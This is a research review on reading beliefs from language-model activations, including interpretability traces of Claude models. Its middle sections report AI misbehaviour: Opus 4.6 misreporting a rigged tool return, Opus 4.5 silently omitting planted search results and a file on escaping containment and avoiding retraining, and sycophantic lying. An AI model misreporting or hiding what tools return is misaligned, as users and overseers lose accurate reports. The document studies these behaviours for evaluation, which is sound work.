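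The study's large gains on TruthfulQA needed a direction built from TruthfulQA examples. With the direction from ARC-Challenge, three small models gained only 4.8 to 12.9 points, so much of the improvement may have come from learning what right answers look like in that test. The method also failed on free-form answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Picking a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 46.7%.

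Output-based scores can fail in less obvious ways. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested the default version of P(True) in a maintained software library. The library looked up the probability of "True" at a point where the model writes something else, such as an answer letter. The resulting score was no better than chance at identifying the Qwen3 models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and worse than chance on trivia questions, so almost any probe would look good in comparison.

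Studies with stronger baselines have found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a combination of several output-based signals and found real but modest gains. AUROC rose by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

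These two studies predict which questions a model gets right, while *Inside-Out* ranks different answers to the same question, so they don't refute it. Models probably hold some answers that they almost never produce. But 40% seems a poor guide to how much an evaluator who questions a model carefully would miss, since a better way of asking might close part of the gap.

### What else a probe might be reading

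A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without using information specific to that model. Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe that detects hard questions will do well. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's correctness from a different model's activations. They used three models of similar size, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and gave the probes activations from the question alone.

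On full test sets, probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own activations for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a prediction of one model's success was also a good predictor of another's.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset. In mathematics there was still no advantage. Models seem to carry some private information about which facts they can recall, but it is a small part of what a typical correctness probe detects.

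Another possibility is that probes detect recall rather than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) divided models' factual errors into two kinds. Some errors come from a strong association with the subject, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In others, the model has learned little about the subject and produces a plausible answer. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. A large change meant the error depended on an association with that name.

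For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated errors without such an association from correct answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs for association-driven errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. Association-driven errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

This is a problem for detecting errors from activations, but less of one for measuring belief. A model that confidently places Obama's birth in Chicago holds a false belief, and a probe for belief should give that statement a high reading. A strong association might also produce a high reading even when the model would abandon the answer if challenged, which would be a more serious problem for measuring belief.

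In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) found that probes can track whether a model stands by an answer. They collected wrong answers that three models could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation. A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, then give her correct birthplace when asked directly. The models took back at most about a quarter of these answers. Probes trained on ordinary true and false answers were poor at separating right from wrong here, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back.

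Yang and Jia call this reading a "momentary belief". It can contradict the model's answer to a direct question a moment later, so it isn't the stable latent belief that closed-book testing is meant to measure. An evaluator should compare the reading with the model's direct answer before drawing conclusions from a probe.

Continuing a conversation can also change a probe's reading. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged to the same questions after the user replied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, as we would hope. But it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model kept a wrong answer after the user asked again without offering new evidence. Tran concludes that the probe tracks how persistent an answer is, not whether it is true.

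The result held on questions the probe had not been trained on. There was some support for it in Llama 3 8B, but it did not appear reliably in four other models. It is still a reason for caution in tool tests. If a reading rises after a search confirms the model's answer, the page may have strengthened the model's belief, or the model may just have repeated its answer. A run with another turn but no new information would help separate these explanations.

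Probes often fail when the task or wording changes. Armstrong and colleagues computed correctness directions for different tests and found that most were nearly at right angles to one another. Using the direction from science questions to choose sentence endings lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points. Poulis and colleagues found that probes worked best on simple recall and much less well when a statement required several steps to check. They also found that telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary true-or-false probes worked under controlled conditions but transferred poorly, and attributed this to features that only partly overlap with truth.

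The models' own representations of truth seem to depend on wording, so the probes are only partly at fault. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, and trained new probes on the altered versions. Llama 3.1 8B's activations separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the original wording, but separation got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text. Servedio et al. (2025) raise the related concern that many probing studies use artificial statements unlike anything a model would write.

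### Controls for a claim about belief

A good test score is therefore not enough to show that a probe reads belief. At a minimum, a claim about belief needs these five controls:

| Control | What the evaluator does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe again with "true" and "false" assigned at random | A probe flexible enough to fit anything |
| Another model's activations | Trains the same kind of probe on a different model reading the same text | A signal in the text that any model would pick up |
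| New domains | Tests on subjects and formats absent from training | Quirks of one dataset |
| Negated statements | Tests on claims such as "Perey did not discover francium" | Cues in the wording |
| Causal intervention | Shifts the activations along the direction and looks for a change in behaviour | Information that is present but that the model doesn't use |

Shuffled labels are a useful check because, with 4,096 numbers per token and only 1,600 statements, a linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly whatever the labels are. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the probe has learned a real pattern. On held-out statements, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5. If it scores much higher, the test set has probably leaked into the training set, perhaps through near-identical statements.

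When comparing the model with another, the evaluator should include questions on which the two disagree, since agreement can hide a real difference. In the francium case, the second model would read the same conversation, including the page the tool returned. If its activations predicted the first model's answers just as well, the probe might be responding to how persuasive the page is rather than to the first model's belief.

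Testing a probe on new domains and negated statements takes little effort, and many probes fail. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann examined failed on negated statements even when their training data included some. An evaluator should also compare the probe with the best available output-based score, using the same labelled examples for both where possible.

A causal intervention provides the strongest evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the information that the probe has found. Yang and Jia computed a difference-of-means vector *v* from right and wrong answers, then changed the activations *h* at the last token of a new answer:

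*h*′ = *h* ± *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, and pushing towards "correct" brought the rate close to zero. The examples used to find the direction had nothing to do with taking answers back, which makes it more convincing that the direction influences how firmly a model commits to an answer.

Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" made the models take back right answers as well as wrong ones. A direction for belief would have this effect, but so would one for general doubt, so the result doesn't prove that the direction represents belief. Large shifts can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning, so it is worth repeating the test with random vectors of the same length and checking that the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

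## Tracing a conflict between a tool result and the model's own answer

A probe can show that an answer is present in a model's activations, but when that answer conflicts with a tool's result, the probe doesn't show which of the two produced the model's response. Researchers at Anthropic traced the source of the response in a run where a tool returned 492, the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491.

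Anthropic describes the case in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. Automated audits, in which one model tests another, had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising, usually by giving the expected result instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes the setup in more detail. The user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The developer instructed the model to report results accurately and told it that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons.

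An ordinary test would count this run as a success because 491 is correct. Comparing the log with the reply reveals the false report but doesn't explain it. Anthropic initially found signs of deception in the activations, so it investigated whether the model had meant to mislead the user.

### Two routes to a number

The investigation relied on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

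*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a feature that responds to 91, 191 and 491 might get the label "ends in 91".

An attribution graph then links the features active in one particular run. Researchers estimate how much each feature strengthened or weakened the others, and how much it raised the score of each possible next token. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another. In this run, the graph contained two competing routes:

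- **From the tool return:** an "ends in 92" feature was active on the 492 that the tool had sent back. Attention to that text raised the score of 492.
- **From the question:** the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature was active there, and attention back to it raised the score of 491.

The second route was stronger, so the model wrote 491. This is unusually direct evidence that the model answered mainly from its own earlier calculation, even though it had called a tool and received a result.

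The graph doesn't show how often the model would give that answer on other runs. A lead of *d* points in the scores gives odds of e^*d* to 1. If 491 led 492 by one point, and every other token had negligible probability, the model would write 491 about 73% of the time and 492 about 27%.

### Signs of deception after the answer

Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive. In the graph, attention to the earlier calculation explained the substitution without a plan to mislead. The timing also supported this conclusion, since features related to deception and mistakes were active on tokens after the model had written 491, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception at the misreported number but not before it.

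Such features could appear late because the activations also reflect what the model has already written in its reply. Before the model wrote a number, the context contained the tool's result of 492 and no false claim about it. Once the model had written 491, the context contained a false report, which the model could recognise as misleading even if it had not planned to mislead. Anthropic thinks this is what happened.

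Part of Anthropic's evidence came from an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a version that answers a researcher's questions about the activations. Anthropic instead trained an early version of Opus 4.6 to write 256 tokens of free text about each activation. The text for the token after "491" included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, the model wrote doubts such as "hmm, are you sure?"

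The evidence about where the number came from is stronger than the evidence about what the model intended. The model could have written that the tool returned 492 and that this looked wrong, and the two routes don't explain why it didn't. The descriptions show no sign of deception before the number, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because they can miss things. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no mention of this suspicion in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

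The oracle described the model as giving a "subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer to the problem. It was wrong only as a report of what the tool had returned.

### Search results that the model left out

A case from the previous model suggests how training could encourage this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the case, which involved an unfinished version of that model. An auditing model played the user and made up the tool results. As in the arithmetic case, the instructions said that the user would not see the tool calls or results.

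The user asked what the model would most like to look up. The model searched for breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and got back fake news reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. Its answer didn't mention these reports. It told the user that, "looking at recent developments", the field was making progress, and gave a summary based on its training. Someone who saw only that the model had searched would probably think the summary came from the search results.

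Anthropic examined the run with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. On the fake reports, a feature related to prompt injection (text planted in a document or tool return to manipulate a model) was active. Just before the reply, a feature for ignoring prompt injections became active, and Anthropic also found one for "holding back one's true thoughts". As the reply went on, the feature for ignoring injections stayed active, along with one for fake explanations.

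Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly identified the results as planted, which may have led it to leave them out, and that it internally represented the omission as concealment. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause was training that taught the model to ignore suspicious or malformed tool outputs. Anthropic did not find the behaviour very concerning in itself, but considered it undesirable for a model to treat ignoring an attack as hiding something from the user.

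Some evidence beyond the one run supports this explanation. Anthropic monitored the same features in a random subset of transcripts from reinforcement learning and found the pattern in a number of them, though it gave no rate. In one transcript, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. Text sampled from the model outside its assistant role was also largely consistent with the feature evidence.

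In a second case of omission, an earlier version of the model received two versions of the same file because the auditor made a formatting error. One contained harmless advice, and the other explained how to escape containment and avoid retraining. The model told the user only about the harmless one. A user would want to know about the other, so a habit of silently dropping suspicious text can do harm even if it began as a defence.

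Labels such as "deception" also need careful interpretation. Anthropic found that a feature it had labelled "fraud/deception" was active when Opus 4.5 played a human character in a harmless role-play. The label may have been too narrow, though Anthropic could not rule out that the model did represent the role-play as deceptive. Similar features in the 491 case could therefore indicate a mismatch between the reply and the facts, without any intention to deceive.

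### Predicting tool errors from an internal conflict

These traces explain single runs after the fact. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether a signal of conflict could predict errors across many runs. They studied a different conflict, between the tool a model habitually calls and the tools available to it.

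Researchers measured a model's habit of choosing a particular tool by removing the list of tools, sampling ten responses to each request, and recording how often the model named its most common choice. If it named the same tool in seven of the ten responses, the habit had a strength of 0.7. They then replaced that tool with an equivalent one under another name. Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool on 18.3% of requests where its habit was weakest and 79.0% where it was strongest. When the available tool matched the habit, the error rate stayed between about 5% and 6%.

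Newer models also had trouble with renamed tools. For GPT-6.1 Sol, errors in choosing a tool rose from 3.9% to 19.6% when the researchers substituted an equivalent tool with a different name.

Qi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish requests with a conflict from those without one, using the activations at the last token of the input. That is before the model writes its call, so the reading can serve as a warning. They did this for conflicts over the choice of tool and over the names of the arguments, which are the inputs a tool expects. The table shows the probes' accuracy, along with three controls:

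| Condition | Tool choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Tool choice, Qwen 3.5 9B | Argument names, Llama 3.1 8B | Argument names, Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 87.2% | 85.6% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| Random labels | 50.8% | 50.4% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Request only, no tool list | 53.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| New tool name, but no conflict | 61.8% | 59.6% | – | – |

The probes passed the random-label check, with accuracy close to 50%. With the request alone, accuracy was 51.0–53.2%, so they weren't just detecting certain kinds of request. The last control gave the tool an unfamiliar name that still fitted the model's habit. The probes distinguished these cases from the originals somewhat better than chance, so part of the signal was novelty.

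The probe's score also predicted mistakes. Among requests with a conflict over the choice of tool, it separated errors from correct choices with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. Llama chose the wrong tool 19.6% of the time in the fifth of requests with the lowest scores and 81.2% of the time in the fifth with the highest.

The probe might also be partly detecting that no tool on the list looks suitable, an explanation the novelty control doesn't fully exclude. In the researchers' example, the conflicting name for a weather tool was "geo_obs_historical", while the control name was "retrieve_weather_data". The first conflicts with the model's habit, but it also describes the job less well. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a decisive test would change the strength of the habit while keeping the tools the same, which is hard to do in a trained model.

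The probe also triggered a correction. When its score was high, the software increased the model's attention to the names and descriptions of the available tools, and errors in choosing a tool fell by 9.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that the signal is useful, but it doesn't show that the signal causes errors, because the correction changed attention to the tool list instead of the signal. It is not yet known whether a similar probe could predict when a model will misreport a tool return.

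### When the description comes from the describing model

Activation oracles use a second language model to describe activations, and its descriptions may draw on its own knowledge. Simple probes mostly avoid this problem. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into text. One inserts an activation into a language model without extra training, and the other trains the describing model to answer questions about activations.

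The first test, a common one, asks about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method averaged 64%, but so did a Llama model that received only the original text and no activations. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that the describing model has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text says.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. When a person's name hinted at details such as their country, the describing model could often guess those details correctly. When they shuffled the details among the people, the describing model's answers matched the original details better than the ones the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up details, both methods scored zero.

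The activations contained at least some of the missing information. In a larger version of the test with made-up details, a simple probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. The two description methods still scored zero, even after the researchers trained the describing model on the same kind of biographies. Describing models can therefore miss knowledge that the target has, as well as add knowledge that it lacks.

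These were small models and early methods. Anthropic's activation oracle seems to be the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published as a natural language autoencoder. It includes a second network that tries to rebuild the original activation from the written description. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

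FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried a good deal of information about the activations. But a description can score well overall and still contain false statements. They found that false claims about the input text were common and did not become rarer with training. They also acknowledge that the describing model could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

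In the 491 case, a describing model might recover the gist of the exchange from the activation and itself infer deception from the mismatch between the report and the tool result. The researchers' rule of thumb is to trust general themes more than details, and to trust claims more when they recur across several tokens. Deception was a theme, but it appeared only at the misreported number, so it deserves less weight than a theme that ran through the whole reply.

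Oracles can also miss particular concepts, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with such blind spots. Asking an oracle how sure it is may not help, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that written confidence could be a poor guide to correctness. Researchers are still working out how to measure these failures. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes a standard way to compare how often different autoencoders make things up.

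The main finding about the 491 doesn't depend on any of these descriptions, because the attribution graph identified the two routes separately. The claim that Opus 4.6 later recognised its report as deceptive depends partly on them, but the features and the sampled user replies also support it. Li and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply directly to the Opus 4.5 case, where the internal evidence came from features, or to Qi and colleagues' work, which used ordinary probes.

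### What a systematic study would need

The two Anthropic cases show that a model can replace or leave out a tool return, but not how often this happens or whether it usually has the same cause. They are also not a random sample, since they came from audits designed to find unusual behaviour. Even if half of all such misreports were deliberate, a single randomly chosen case would have a 50% chance of not being deliberate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty were deliberate, researchers would need to trace 59 random cases and find no deliberate ones (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), assuming the method always recognises a deliberate misreport.

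A larger study could work like this:

1. Choose several hundred questions and measure how consistently the model answers each one without tools.
2. Supply returns that are correct, wrong, or correct but surprising. Vary whether the instructions say that the user can see them, since both Anthropic cases involved hidden outputs.
3. Grade the final answer and the report of the tool's output separately, over repeated runs.
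4. Trace a random sample of the misreports, along with some runs in which the model reported the same false return accurately.
5. Suppress the features for the earlier calculation and check whether the model now reports the tool's number. Suppress unrelated features of similar strength for comparison.
6. Train a probe for conflicts between the return and the closed-book answer. Test it with random labels, with the question alone, with the return alone, and with surprising returns that don't contradict the model's answer.
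7. Give any describing model the transcript without the activations, to see how much of its description it would have written anyway.

Step 5 would test the explanation of the 491 case most directly. If suppressing the earlier calculation made the model report 492, that would be strong evidence that the calculation caused the substitution. If the model still wrote 491, the graph would be missing something important.

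Outside researchers could start with open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several of them. Compute would still limit the number of cases, since describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and that group considers it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

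## Comparing the model with its base version

Anthropic's traces show where an answer came from in a single run, but not when the model acquired it. If an assistant answers "francium" without tools, or searches every time someone asks about a discovery, it could have learned to do so in pretraining or in post-training, which now often includes practice with tools. An evaluator who has the base model can ask it the same questions. If the base model also answers "francium", it had learned the fact by the end of pretraining. If only the post-trained model refuses a question or repeats whatever a web page claims, that tendency probably came from post-training.

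A failure by the base model is harder to interpret, because post-training may have taught the model the fact or only taught it to produce a fact it already held.

### The two-by-two design

Base models call tools unreliably because they have had little or no training in writing requests in the format that the software expects. If each model ran its own searches, a difference in scores could come from badly written calls. The evaluator therefore records one set of tool returns and pastes the same text into both models' prompts. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

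| | No evidence | Same recorded returns | Added by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% | 70% | 32 points |
| Post-trained model | 42% | 71% | 29 points |
| Added by post-training | 4 points | 1 point | −3 points |

The last number is the interaction, which measures how much post-training changed the benefit of the evidence: (71 − 42) − (70 − 38) = −3. In this example, pretraining seems to account for most of the closed-book score, and the base model uses evidence about as well as the assistant does.

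The −3 doesn't mean that post-training made the model worse at using evidence, because the post-trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct. Evidence removed nearly the same share of error from both models, 32 of 62 points (52%) for the base model and 29 of 58 (50%) for the post-trained one. With 500 questions, and treating the four scores as independent, the 95% interval would also extend about eight points either side of −3, though asking the same questions in all four conditions usually narrows it.

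If the recorded returns come from the post-trained model's own searches, the queries may contain its guesses and bring back pages that support them. Writing the queries independently of both models is fairer. Even then, the design measures what the models know and how well they use evidence, but not whether they would have searched at all.

Larger interactions seem possible. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cuconasu and others in which base models outperformed instruction-tuned ones when both received retrieved text.

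The same layout works for any change to the weights. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) applied it to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. On one test, RWKU, unlearning lowered the closed-book score from 57.7 to 44.6, but the unlearned model scored 68.6 with tools, higher than the original model's closed-book score. On a test about books, unlearning lowered the closed-book score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8. An evaluator who tested only with tools could easily conclude that the unlearning had done very little.

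### What post-training changes inside a model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such differences inside models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement and a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE".

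The resulting maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. That may overstate the match a little, because the researchers set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and shared zeros count as agreement. They also copied activations between the two versions, which almost always worked from the base model to the post-trained one but often failed in the other direction. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

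Truth directions transferred well from the base model to the post-trained model. When classifying the post-trained model's activations, a probe trained on the base model and a probe trained on the post-trained model itself differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points on all six datasets.

Refusal directions did not carry over from the base model to the post-trained one. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. So if an assistant declines a question that its base model answers, post-training most likely changed its willingness to answer without removing its knowledge of the fact.

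*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the finding about truth directions. It reports results on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. After post-training, a truth direction may still work for plain statements but fail when someone in the conversation has proposed an answer.

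In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) located part of this change in Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They measured how far each head's output could restore the model's original answer, with 1 meaning full restoration. The average effect of the ten strongest heads for retrieving answers barely changed after post-training, from 0.117 to 0.118. The average for the ten strongest heads for carrying a stated opinion rose from 0.051 to 0.116. In this comparison, the wrong answer was asserted without a speaker, as it might be in a search result. Post-training may therefore make models more responsive to false tool returns, but Chen and colleagues did not test tools.

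In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) provides the best evidence that a base model can hold information it fails to express. He gave the base and post-trained versions of six models the same plain prompts and asked whether negated statements about geography were true. The table compares probes with the models' own answers for four of the six models. The scores are d′, which measures how well true and false statements separate. Zero is chance, negative values mean the order is reversed, and 4.54 is the highest value this test could measure.

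| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Apertus base model's answers were worse than chance even though a probe could separate the statements perfectly. An evaluator who compared only answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had taught the model these facts.

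Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and their d′ was 0.34 lower on average after post-training, although probes could still tell the texts apart. He searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge authorship.

He then tested the effect of training data by fine-tuning OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. On new articles, d′ was 4.28 with the extra examples and −0.30 without them. On short chat messages, the same examples lowered d′ to −0.58, which is below chance. A few thousand examples can therefore change a model's answers a great deal without teaching it anything new about the world.

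Laubrock also found that probes trained on one version of a model worked well on the other at the tokens of the text itself, but much less well in the later layers at the position where the model forms its answer. An evaluator who fits a probe to the base model should therefore check it again on the post-trained one.

### How search training affects memory

Reinforcement learning can improve closed-book recall even when it involves no search. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an already post-trained model, to answer trivia questions from memory. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same set, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a set of real Google queries. The gains on other datasets suggest that the model learned to recall more of what it had already stored. Under strict matching, which requires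 the exact wording of a reference answer, the trivia score rose more, from 36.5% to 63.6%. Most of this larger gain probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

Training with search can hide closed-book knowledge without removing it. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One, Search-R1, was trained with a search engine and the other without. Search-R1 searched on every question and scored 39.4%. When made to answer from memory, it scored 27.6%, the same as the model trained without search. Search training doesn't seem to have reduced its recall relative to the other model, although the two may know different facts. The result doesn't show how either model compares with the original base model.

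Whether a model always searches depends on the details of its training. The training of Search-R1, like that of the agents in *REDSearcher*, rewarded only the final answer. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) instead credited each step separately, according to how much it changed the estimated chance of a correct answer. On questions it could answer from memory, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used tools 53% less often than a version trained with the Search-R1 method, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher.

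Rewarding only the outcome can also train a model to stop searching. In one experiment in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100% between training steps 300 and 400. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and then to 19.2% by step 500. Once no runs used search, a score labelled "with search" would have been a closed-book score.

Tool lift can shrink during training for less obvious reasons. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model with tools for examining images, and the lift peaked at 6.4 points before falling to 3.6. The model may have learned to do some of the tools' work itself. But the model's performance had also declined from its peak, so the smaller lift alone doesn't prove that it learned to do so. Testing each saved version with and without tools would show which score had changed.

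### Models that learned fewer facts

Comparing a model with its base version can't isolate the effect of stored knowledge, because both versions had the same pretraining. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) instead changed the pretraining text, replacing most names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders. "Marguerite Perey discovered francium" would become something like "PERSON12 discovered francium". They trained pairs of small models with the same design and settings, one on ordinary text and one on the altered text. At test time, software replaced names with placeholders in the input to the model trained on altered text, and restored the names in its answers.

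The intervention removed most factual recall. In the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text, closed-book accuracy on LAMA, a test of simple facts, was 27.3% for the ordinary model and 2.1% for the altered one. Both then used the same Wikipedia search tool and could choose whether to call it:

| Test | Score, ordinary | Score, altered | Searched, ordinary | Searched, altered | Unsupported answers, ordinary | Unsupported answers, altered |
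|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 44.9 | 41% | 56% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 61.7 | 38% | 49% | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 80.6 | 84.8 | 34% | 47% | 14.9% | 8.6% |

The altered model searched more often, which could explain its higher scores. But it also scored 9.2 points higher on Natural Questions and 10.6 points higher on TriviaQA when both models received retrieved passages on every question, so it seems to have used evidence better as well.

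The altered model scored 61.7 on TriviaQA but searched on only 49% of the questions, so at least 12.7 points must have come from questions on which it didn't search. That is hard to reconcile with the model having almost no factual recall. The score may leave out questions the model declined, or the model may have learned some answers when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned it on each test's training questions.

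A further experiment suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main reason a model trained on altered text uses evidence better. Cohen and colleagues took an ordinary model and continued its pretraining on the altered text. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model trained on altered text from the start scored 2.9%. But its score on questions with supporting text rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, about three quarters of the way to the other model's 48.1%. Practice at using supplied text may have mattered more than loss of knowledge, although the continued model also had extra training. It is unclear whether these results would hold for models hundreds of times larger.

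### Sampling outside the assistant role

When no base model is available, evaluators can partly approximate one by sampling from the post-trained model outside its assistant role. The model receives a chat as a single text, with markers showing who is speaking. Evaluators can leave out the markers and have the model continue an encyclopedia entry that begins "Francium was discovered in 1939 by", or they can end the prompt where the user's next message would begin and have the model write that message.

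Anthropic uses such samples in its system cards as supporting evidence. This method produced the doubtful user messages in the 491 case and part of the evidence in the Opus 4.5 case.

This method may reduce the influence of post-training, which often trains the model only on the assistant's side of a conversation. Laubrock cites work by Minder and others suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the chat markers. If an assistant declines to name a drug dose but completes the same sentence in a textbook passage, it probably has the answer.

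However, the weights are still the post-trained ones, so the method can't show what the model knew before post-training. The new text also gives the model a new role, so when it writes a suspicious user's message, it may be predicting what such a user would say, regardless of what it represents about the answer.

### Why base models are hard to test fairly

Base models are very sensitive to prompt format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompts contained chat markers. The study had to use plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the post-trained one, so its comparison could not separate the effect of training from that of prompt format.

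Worked examples can help a base model follow a task, but they can also change its answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked models to list properties of abstract concepts, and the base versions needed three examples to produce usable output. When two of the examples emphasised one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the post-trained models. An evaluator should give both models the same examples and repeat the test with different sets.

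Even if the prompt is matched, relying on just one could easily give a misleading result for a particular model. In Laubrock's authorship tests, the measured effect of post-training had an average size of 0.43, and moving the question from after the text to before it changed that effect by 0.30 on average.

A base model also imitates many kinds of writer. After a quiz question, it might continue with a confident wrong answer like one on a forum, or with another question, even if it would complete an encyclopedia entry on the same fact correctly. Chen and colleagues avoided "I believe the answer is" with their base model because the model has no settled convention about whom "I" refers to. Testing the same fact in several kinds of document helps to show whether the model lacks the fact or is imitating a writer who wouldn't state it correctly.

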